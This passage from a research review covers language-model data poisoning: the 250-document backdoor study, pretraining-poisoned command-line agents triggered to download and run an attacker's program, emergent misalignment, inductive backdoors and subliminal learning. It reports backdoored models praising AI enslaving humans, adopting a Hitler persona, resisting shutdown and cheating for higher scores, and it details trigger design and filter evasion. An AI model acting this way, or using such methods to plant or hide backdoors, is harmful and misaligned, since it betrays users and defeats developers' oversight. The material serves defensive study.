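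Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger models apparently harder to poison. Excluding it makes the backdoor trend significant at nearly every stage of training. Bowen and colleagues argue that the result without Gemma 2 is the more worrying one if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever made Gemma 2 different. They also point out that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison, which could make the trend look reversed even if the larger models weren't especially robust.

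Earlier evidence was also mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack with 100 poisoned examples that caused a model with 3 billion parameters to make more than twice as many of the planted errors as one with 770 million. But as Bowen and colleagues note, the largest model was the least affected by the same researchers' second attack, which was meant to degrade general performance.

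Souly and colleagues combine the two lines of work and conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. Their own experiments support only the weaker claim that it did not get harder. The stronger claim also depends on the premise that a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents, which is reasonable, but they did not measure it.

### Newer results on what sets the count

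As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication with models above 13 billion parameters, but several newer studies are relevant to when a fixed number of poisoned documents can be expected to work.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made a backdoor stronger. Their simplest example is a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each, and labelled them all as 7. They also trained the network on other digits with correct labels. The network then misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

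Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone are ambiguous. The network can learn to predict the label from the patch or from the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. Clean images of the same digits rule out the shapes, which leaves the patch. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. In one experiment, they used 600 poisoned examples to train a model to adopt a 19th-century persona for users with a certain name, but the persona appeared in only about 8% of its answers to them. Adding 20,000 similar clean examples raised this to 72%. A minimum amount of poison was still necessary. A second model reached 77% with 600 poisoned examples but only 8% with 100.

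These findings are more consistent with the 2025 results than they might seem. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The training data already contained the contrast between requests with and without the trigger, so more clean data had little to add. For defenders, the newer study shows a risk in testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone. The data may look harmless in that test but still plant a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean examples of the same kind.

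The count also rises with the complexity of the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), researchers used up to 10,000 samples to fine-tune models on triggers made of one to ten separate strings, all of which had to be present for the backdoor to fire. Some runs with nine strings failed to learn the rule within that limit, as did most runs with ten. An attacker who wants a very selective trigger, perhaps to avoid setting it off by accident, may need much more poison.

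Poison that works without a trigger may follow a different rule. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using poison that favoured one company over a rival. At a given poison rate, the resulting bias was roughly the same at every size, even though the largest model had 20 times as much training data as the smallest, and so 20 times as much poison. If the amount of poison alone determined the bias, the bias should have grown with model size, unless it had already reached a ceiling. However, the poison for each experiment came from just 40 short texts, so the larger models were trained on more repetitions of the same texts. The result weakly suggests that diluting poison with more clean data could still protect large models against attempts to shift their opinions.

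In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general damage and also worked with poison rates. They corrupted a portion of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, and both the exponent and the overall level of damage increased with model size. Their study had no trigger or hidden behaviour, so it does not test the 250-document result. The claim that "larger models are easier to poison" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether the poison does general damage or plants a hidden behaviour.

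### What the study left open

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish or German during pretraining, but planted a harmful behaviour only during fine-tuning. Their pretraining experiments therefore didn't test whether a few hundred web pages could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant than gibberish. The work on complex triggers also gives some reason to expect that they would require more documents, though a complicated trigger is different from a complicated behaviour.

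Nor did the team test realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues later did, but with models of at most 4 billion parameters.

Vassilev and colleagues cite 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. That would be 42 times the data of the 13B model, while the study covered about a 20-fold increase from its smallest standard run to its largest. At 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up roughly one token in 26 million. The trend might well continue that far, since nothing in the results shows it weakening, but the study did not test it at that scale. Matsuoka similarly accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible but denies that it proves 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

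Public accounts of Souly and colleagues' study differed in how closely they kept to the range it tested. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a summary by the government institute that co-led the work, refers to "every model we tested" and gives the sizes. In its post, Anthropic limited the claim to its experimental setup and to simple, low-stakes backdoors, but also wrote without qualification that model size does not matter. Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two Oxford researchers on the project, said the finding held "regardless of model size or training data volume" and mentioned the 13B model only in the next sentence.

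Press coverage left out that range. Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, told *Fortune* readers that the same few files had affected "the largest models on the market", which nobody had tested. Nolan does add that gibberish is unlikely to pose much risk in frontier models, and quotes one of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis, as saying that continued training on clean data seems to weaken the poison. It would also be wrong to call the effect permanent, given his remark and the team's own experiments.

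*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* later used 250 documents as the target when estimating how many web pages an attacker would have to try. It also tested synthetic rewriting, in which a developer has a language model rephrase web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims intact. It would therefore block the one kind of pretraining attack for which 250 documents are known to be enough, but let through much of the poison meant to plant false claims. Nobody has established how many documents that kind of attack needs.

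## An agent backdoored through pretraining text alone

The 250-document experiments ended before post-training, so they could not show whether poisoned web text would affect the assistant a company releases. In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then post-trained the models into chatbots on clean data. In 2026, Hu and colleagues tried the same with agents, which can do damage by running commands as well as by writing text.

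### Earlier evidence from chatbots

Zhang and colleagues trained models in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They tried four attacks, each on separate models. One planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and another made it repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. A third aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and biased the model's comparisons for every user, favouring one product over its rival or a false statement over a true one.

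After clean fine-tuning and preference training, the poisoned chatbots answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Without the trigger, their output looked the same as a clean model's. The copying backdoor and the biased comparisons also lasted. In models above 1 billion parameters, the copying backdoor extracted more text than a handwritten extraction prompt got from clean models.

The backdoor for harmful requests failed, and the two versions of the paper explain the failure differently. In the 2024 preprint, the researchers credited ordinary safety training with overwriting it. In the peer-reviewed version, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, because it required coherent answers to harmful requests. The first explanation would have been good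 news for defenders, but under the corrected one, the experiment doesn't show whether safety training can remove such a backdoor, because the backdoor barely worked beforehand.

The team also lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack. The effect was clear at 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues later failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (420,000). Both amounts fall between the team's two figures, although the poisoned documents differed.

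Zhang and colleagues describe their work as an approximation of commercial training. Their models saw about 5% of the data in a full training run, and post-training included no reinforcement learning.

### Training an agent on poisoned web text

A command-line agent turns plain-language requests into terminal commands. Hu and colleagues wanted theirs to write one fixed command after a trigger, which would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again, so the same backdoor could serve purposes the attacker had not thought of when the model was trained.

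The researchers used the architecture of the open Qwen3 models in three sizes, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They scattered the poisoned documents through that text at random. All later training used clean data. They fine-tuned the models on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus about 15,000 safety examples. They then gave the models preference training on safety, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

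They compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is a mock conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the planted command, so the model can learn by imitation. A declaration states the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. With no conversation to imitate, the model has to apply the fact later, in a setting that didn't appear in the document.

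The study also compared two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that almost never appears in normal text. It won't fire by accident, but the attacker has to get it in front of the agent after release, for instance by putting it on a page the agent reads. An ordinary trigger is a kind of text that already appears in the chosen victim's work, so the victim supplies it unknowingly. The attacker needs no further access, and a filter cannot delete the trigger from the agent's input without disrupting legitimate work.

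Hu and colleagues describe their measurement as end to end, and it runs from the poisoned dataset through every stage of training to the finished agent. But they put the documents into the dataset themselves and did not test whether a crawler would collect them or a developer's filters would keep them. They also scored the text the agents wrote instead of running the commands, though a second model judged that nearly all the commands from the declaration-trained agents would have worked.

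### Results at a 0.1% poison rate

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With the ordinary trigger, the 4B agent trained on declarations wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the agent trained on demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learnt reply but not a learnt fact, because nothing in the conversations contradicts the fact.

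The table gives the results for declarations after all post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger: single attempt | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

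The risk in a single use was 50.9%, though the 92.7% figure is easy to mistake for it. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?"), a 2026 Chinese news article from 凤凰网, warns readers about this mistake.

The rare-trigger figures also show that some prompts set off the backdoor much more readily than others. If every attempt on every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success, the command would have appeared at least once in 32 attempts on about 44% of prompts. It actually appeared on 10.5%. A defender who tried a suspected trigger on a few prompts could easily miss the backdoor, even after repeating each prompt many times.

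Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the requests they appeared in. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a program can be a natural step. The rare trigger appeared in unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing software. The ordinary trigger did generalise well, since the 4B agent responded almost equally often to examples that were in the poisoned documents and examples that weren't.

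Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7B agents ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-attempt measure, and the best 0.6B agent (30.6%) beat the worst 1.7B agent. All three 4B agents scored above 87%. The rise is fairly convincing for the ordinary trigger and less so for the rare one, where the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap.

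Clean post-training mostly exposed the backdoor and did little to remove it. Just after pretraining, one of the 4B models wrote the command on only 1.3% of ordinary-trigger prompts in 32 attempts, because it had not yet learnt the conversation format. After fine-tuning, every 4B model was above 83%. Preference training changed little, and reinforcement learning slightly lowered the average for the rare trigger but not for the ordinary one at 4B. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor, then bring it out by training the model to be an agent.

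Normal tests would not have exposed the agents either. On 300 ordinary terminal requests, none of the poisoned agents wrote the command. On the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Agents trained without poison never wrote it, with or without a trigger. The researchers ran no equivalent check on the setup requests used for the ordinary trigger, so it is less certain how precisely that backdoor distinguishes its target from similar requests.

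Poisoning barely changed capability scores. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Once made into agents, the models trained on declarations exactly matched the reference command on 11.5% of terminal requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Both exact-match scores are low, even allowing for tasks with several correct answers, and these agents are much less capable than commercial ones.

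Reinforcement learning can have a very different effect when the planted behaviour helps the model earn rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026), poisoned fine-tuning data taught agents to consult a tool that the attacker controlled. The tool gave correct answers, so agents earned more reward by using it than by working alone. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the attack success rate from 0–0.2% to 40–98% on inputs like those used in training, and to 13–30% on others. The command that Hu and colleagues planted offered no such advantage, but a backdoor that almost never fires at one stage of training may still fire often after the next.

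### Lower rates and larger models

At 0.1%, the poison was 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the 250-document study. Anthropic's post on that earlier study had called it unrealistic to assume an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, because this implies volumes of poison that would probably never exist. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 11 billion. Runs with much less poison are therefore a better guide to what a stranger on the web could do.

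Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate for the 4B model to 0.0005%, using declarations and the rare trigger. The poison was 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in the 250-document study. The finished agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and the rate for a single attempt was 0.07%. It never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor had likely survived.

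This was a single training run, though, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to chance. The 92.7% was measured with the ordinary trigger, so it shouldn't be combined with this result. With 2,500 documents, the ordinary trigger had no effect in the finished 0.6B and 1.7B agents, and nobody tried that number with the 4B model.

The lowest rate at which the finished agent still showed the behaviour was 0.0005%. The team also did five runs with 250 documents, at rates down to 0.00005%, and the finished agent never showed it. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues. The agent study's 250 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, or roughly 50,000 in total, which is less than an eighth of the text in the earlier study. The documents also had to plant a specific command that would survive post-training.

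The 0.0005% result shows that a fairly small amount of pretraining text can leave a faint backdoor in a finished 4B agent. The implications for larger models depend on whether this kind of behaviour is determined by the number of poisoned tokens or by their share of the training data. With 11 trillion tokens of training data, an attacker would need the same 500,000 poisoned tokens if the number matters, and 55 million if the share does. The main runs cannot separate the two, because every model trained on the same amount of data, so the number and the share always changed together.

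The rise in success with model size cannot settle it either. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, which shows that a larger model can retain more from the same poison, but companies usually increase the data along with the model. In some extra runs, Hu and colleagues scaled the data with the model. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the finished agents reached 0.6% at 0.6B and 20.8% at 1.7B on the 32-attempt measure, while the 4B agent with the same number of documents reached 0.8%. The 1.7B result is about five times the average for 1.7B agents trained with ten times as much poison. Each of these results comes from a single run, so luck may explain much of the pattern, but they give little support to a forecast that success will keep rising as models and datasets grow together.

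Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm it. They add that many developers now train on higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed that a developer could test what survives by planting harmless backdoors at several rates in a large commercial training run and measuring which ones remain at the end.

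### Defences the researchers propose

Hu and colleagues discuss defences but test none. For training data, they suggest preferring trusted sources, giving less weight to anonymous web text and screening for poison. They think screening will be difficult because declarations look like ordinary documents and a filter would have to catch nearly every declaration.

Their own figures suggest that an imperfect filter could still help a great deal. In the 4B runs with the rare trigger, cutting the poison by 90% reduced the single-attempt rate from 3.96% to 0.04%, about a hundredfold, and a filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents might have had a similar effect. The 1.7B run that reached 20.8% is a reason not to rely on this. A filter that misses one poisoned document in ten may also keep missing the same kind of document.

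The researchers consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, and they should work particularly well against the backdoor in this study, because running a program from an unfamiliar server is a recognisable risk. A coding agent that slipped a subtle flaw into a program would be much harder to catch, since each action could look like normal work. The study leaves open whether pretraining text can plant that kind of behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

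## Emergent misalignment and inductive backdoors

The poisoned documents in the agent study stated or demonstrated the planted command, so anyone who read one could have seen what it taught. But fine-tuning data can change a model in ways that are hard to guess from reading the data. A narrow set of bad examples can produce broad harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In an inductive backdoor, the trigger or behaviour never appears in the training data, and the model infers it from a pattern there. Safety researchers discovered and published both effects, which could in principle help a poisoner get past a filter.

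### Insecure code and harmful answers to unrelated questions

A February 2025 preprint made emergent misalignment public, and a peer-reviewed account followed in *Nature*. In that account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests did not mention security, and each answer contained only code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning.

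The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion that a bored user try a dangerous pastime.

To measure the change, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times. They used GPT-4o as a judge to score each answer for harm and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers had selected the eight questions, so these percentages do not predict how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), other researchers found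 that the measured rate also shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds.

Three control experiments helped narrow down the cause. The researchers trained some models on secure code written for the same requests, and others to comply with harmful requests. In the third experiment, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. None of these experiments produced similar misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that the intention implied by the answers matters more than the code itself.

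Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and again found almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When they worded the questions to resemble the training requests, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. An innocent reason for the bad code therefore greatly reduces misalignment, but in at least one model it left some that the original tests could not detect.

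Betley and colleagues also produced models that behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. The *Nature* article mentions this version briefly and doesn't report how often the models misbehaved. This version would give a poisoner both a hidden trigger and harmful behaviour that the training examples never demonstrated.

### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

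A reviewer who knows about security could recognise the insecure code as bad data. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that data with nothing visibly wrong could also change a model broadly. When they trained a model on outdated bird names, it began to answer as though it were the 19th century. They called this weird generalization.

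A more troubling experiment used 90 questions and answers about personal matters. Each answer matched a detail of Adolf Hitler's life but was harmless by itself. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples, so the 90 made up about 2.9% of the dataset. Their answers shared an unusual format that the ordinary examples lacked.

After this training, GPT-4.1 still identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well on ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, the model often took on Hitler's persona. In a replication by Dubiński and colleagues, the model gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked its own name in that format. It also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. The training data contained the trigger format but not Hitler's name or the persona's broader views.

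### Backdoors inferred from a pattern

The December 2025 paper showed that a model can infer the trigger as well. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was the one in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film, the opposite of what it had been trained on. The model connected the year with the behaviour because it knew the films from pretraining, so searching the fine-tuning data for the trigger would have found nothing.

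In another of the paper's experiments, the trigger did appear in the training data. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) replicated this experiment in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The training examples paired one year with content about Israel and three earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel when it answered unrelated questions dated to the later year, including one about intelligence agencies. The trigger was in the data, so the model inferred only the wider bias. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report how often the bias appeared, so the replication shows that the effect exists in a second model but not how strong it is.

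Their attempt to control the backdoor is more informative. They first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features, to compare several conventional backdoors, and found five features that recurred across them. Suppressing one of these features lowered the attack success rate by 96% for one backdoor and 79% for another, even though they had used neither backdoor to select the features.

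The same five features did not activate strongly in the model with the inductive backdoor, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the bias. Only two features consistently controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. A detector designed around conventional backdoors might therefore miss an inductive one, although the evidence comes from one inductive backdoor in one model.

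A model can also learn to respond to a trigger that is absent from its training data when the data contains no meaningful pattern from which to infer it. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to write text that taught models secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the pretraining data. They needed to poison less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. The result is a warning to anyone who hopes to find pretraining poison by searching for the planted behaviour, but the optimised text is very different from a list of harmless facts.

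### Why narrow training has broad effects

One explanation is that a model represents different personas internally, and training on bad examples strengthens a malicious one. The model then becomes more likely to produce insecure code and anything else the persona would say.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's activations directly. The probe for the sleeper agents scored activations along one direction, and researchers can also push activations along such a direction. Betley and colleagues review several studies in which adding or removing a "persona" direction raised or lowered emergent misalignment. In one, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code had strengthened and that became active on questions unrelated to code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that researchers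 have also found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models, and have used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. That earlier work did not establish whether the same internal components produce the behaviour in each model.

Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a purely pretrained model, so the training that turns a model into an assistant cannot be the whole cause. The pretrained model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task. It gave misaligned answers more often than the corresponding assistant model did in the same test, though the researchers warn that insecure code and emergent misbehaviour were sometimes hard to tell apart.

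If personas matter, a behaviour should spread further when the model learns it in a persona close to its usual one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested this by giving a model a persona, such as a competitor's, through text placed before its prompts. The researchers trained the model to cheat on tasks to get a high score. In some runs, they had first trained it to respond with that text as it normally would without it. Without this first step, the cheating stayed largely within the competitor persona, with a gap of 34.6 percentage points on their measure of narrowness. With the first step, the gap fell to 2.0 points. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of persona and behaviour that they tested.

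*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat a model like a person. It proposes to explain the effect by how similarly the model represents the training data and the test questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. A question's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in overlapping ways. This doesn't rule out personas, since a persona could be one of the things that make a model represent two prompts similarly.

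A second explanation concerns what is easiest to learn. The coding examples fit a generally malicious model just as well as one that writes bad code but is otherwise well behaved. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, another 2026 study argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to confine the misalignment to the task by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned in general. This result suggests that ordinary training won't often find such a narrow solution by chance, though it doesn't prove that one is out of reach.

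Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the relationship between narrow and broad learning across many training settings. They compared the rate of a behaviour in the training domain with its rate elsewhere, after converting both with the probit function. This function turns a percentage into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The converted rates fell roughly on a line:

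probit(rate elsewhere) = a + b × probit(rate in the training domain)

With made-up values of a = −1 and b = 1, a model that misbehaves 50% of the time in the training domain would do so 16% of the time elsewhere. If training raised the first rate to 84%, the second would rise to 50%. The researchers found that models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families fell on approximately the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so a developer could reduce the spread of misbehavior only by teaching the narrow task less well.

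By contrast, training only the later layers made the line less steep for unsafe behaviour, so the model could learn the narrow behaviour strongly with less misalignment elsewhere. A relatively narrow solution therefore exists, but training all the layers tends not to reach it. The persona and ease-of-learning explanations are compatible, because an existing persona may be what makes the broad solution easy to reach.

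### Whether a filter would catch the data

Betley and colleagues mention data poisoning as a possible misuse of emergent misalignment. The main reason to take this seriously is that a filter that checks training examples one at a time could reasonably pass every item in the persona dataset, since the harm came from the combination.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested how well people and models can predict such side effects. They used automated searches to find datasets of about 150 examples that looked ordinary but produced one of eight chosen behaviours in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The behaviours included resisting shutdown and threatening the user. The searches produced 6,575 datasets, and the team showed 64 of them to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause.

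The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%, but that overstates its skill, since it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. In 57% of trials, it named the behaviour the search had aimed for. Both the people and the model could read many examples from a dataset together and had a list of the eight possible answers. Detection is harder for a filter that checks one example at a time without such a list.

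The original insecure code would be a poor template for a stealthy attack. Ye and colleagues had a model compare how natural different datasets looked, and it rated the insecure code far below ordinary post-training data. It rated many of their own datasets as natural as the ordinary data. They also cite an accident at Anthropic, where a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to have made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release. Nobody had planted that data, but the accident shows that a leading developer can miss a harmful side effect before release.

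### The access and reliability a poisoner would need

All of the experiments on emergent misalignment and harmless facts described here introduced the data during fine-tuning. In the first, every example contained insecure code. The persona experiment needed only 90 special items, fewer than the 250 documents in the pretraining study, but they made up 2.9% of a small dataset that the model trained on seven times. No later training stage followed that could have disturbed the result. A data supplier or a contributor to a public fine-tuning set might achieve something similar. The experiments provide no evidence that someone could do so by posting the same 90 items on the web.

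A poisoner would also have trouble predicting the result. The same insecure code gave GPT-4.1 more than twice the misalignment rate of GPT-4o and left weaker models almost unaffected. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each of their datasets, and 72% of the datasets had a detectable effect in all five. That is a high rate for data designed around a single small model. But the datasets that were hardest to audit were less likely to affect all five models. The rate was 53% among those whose effects three AI auditors had all failed to predict, compared with 84% among those the auditors had predicted correctly. Many of the effects were also modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again.

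### Ordinary tests and mixed data

The standard form of emergent misalignment is much less stealthy than a conventional backdoor, since a model that praises Nazis in answer to simple questions is unlikely to pass a safety evaluation. A test that only checks for refusals could still miss the misalignment, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

Mixing in good data makes emergent misalignment harder to see. Betley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with ordinary helpful conversations as the good data, and asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer like code.

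| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The good data almost eliminated misaligned answers to the plain questions but left many when the prompt resembled the training data. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the examples were insecure. The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on three questions with a maritime theme.

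Clarke and colleagues' work on clean data suggests a reason. When all the examples are bad, a broadly malicious model fits them. If the dataset also contains good examples of another kind, that model no longer fits, and training favours one that misbehaves only in contexts resembling the bad examples. A poisoner whose examples end up in a large, mostly clean dataset could therefore get a crude backdoor without designing a trigger, though the misaligned answers would be less frequent and the poisoner would have little control over their content.

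### Reversal with clean data

Betley and colleagues report another team's finding that further training on fairly few good examples notably reduces emergent misalignment, even when the examples come from a different field. If so, a developer's normal post-training might undo much of the damage.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found an even quicker reversal in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then switched to sound advice. Just 40 sound examples caused a major drop in misaligned answers, and the model then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Defenders therefore can't safely use the figure of 40 to estimate how much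 clean data they need, and the experiments covered only one model.

Dubiński and colleagues used far more clean data. They took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After the largest run, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the code format as a cue, about one answer in 250 (0.41%) was misaligned. In the terms used for the sleeper agents, this training had suppressed the behaviour without entirely removing it. Still, behaviour that rare would be of little use to most attackers.

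Some developers try to prevent the spread during training instead. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that training changes the model's behaviour less when the instruction is absent. Anthropic has used the technique to train its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. They tried it on the Hitler data. Without an instruction at test time, seven of ten models gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of replies, compared with 31% before. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back in some models.

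The defence had created a new trigger, which an attacker could exploit after learning or guessing the instruction. The risk is smaller when a model trains on its own answers. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 learnt from false answers to trivia questions. When given the training instruction again, it gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and about 22% if another model had written them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing the technique with one that is meant to leave fewer unexpected backdoors.

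This kind of damage is easier to look for than a conventional backdoor in one way, because the cues usually resemble the fine-tuning data, which the developer has. The developer can rewrite its standard safety questions in the style and subject matter of each dataset and ask them again. This test could still miss a trigger that the model inferred from its general knowledge, like the year in the *Terminator* experiment.

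## Subliminal learning and data that looks unrelated

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through generated data that seems unrelated to the trait and does not mention it. This is called subliminal learning. They prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Someone who read all 90 items in the persona dataset together might have noticed whose life they described, but the number lists did not mention owls. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *Subliminal Learning* in 2026.

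### The teacher, the filter and the student

The experiment is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), usually to get a smaller or cheaper model. Cloud's team first gave the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. The teacher then generated material on another subject: number sequences, code or written-out reasoning. The researchers filtered out open and subtle references to the trait, fine-tuned the student on what was left and asked it neutral questions. They trained a control student the same way on material from a model without the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe these steps in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, an independent replication.

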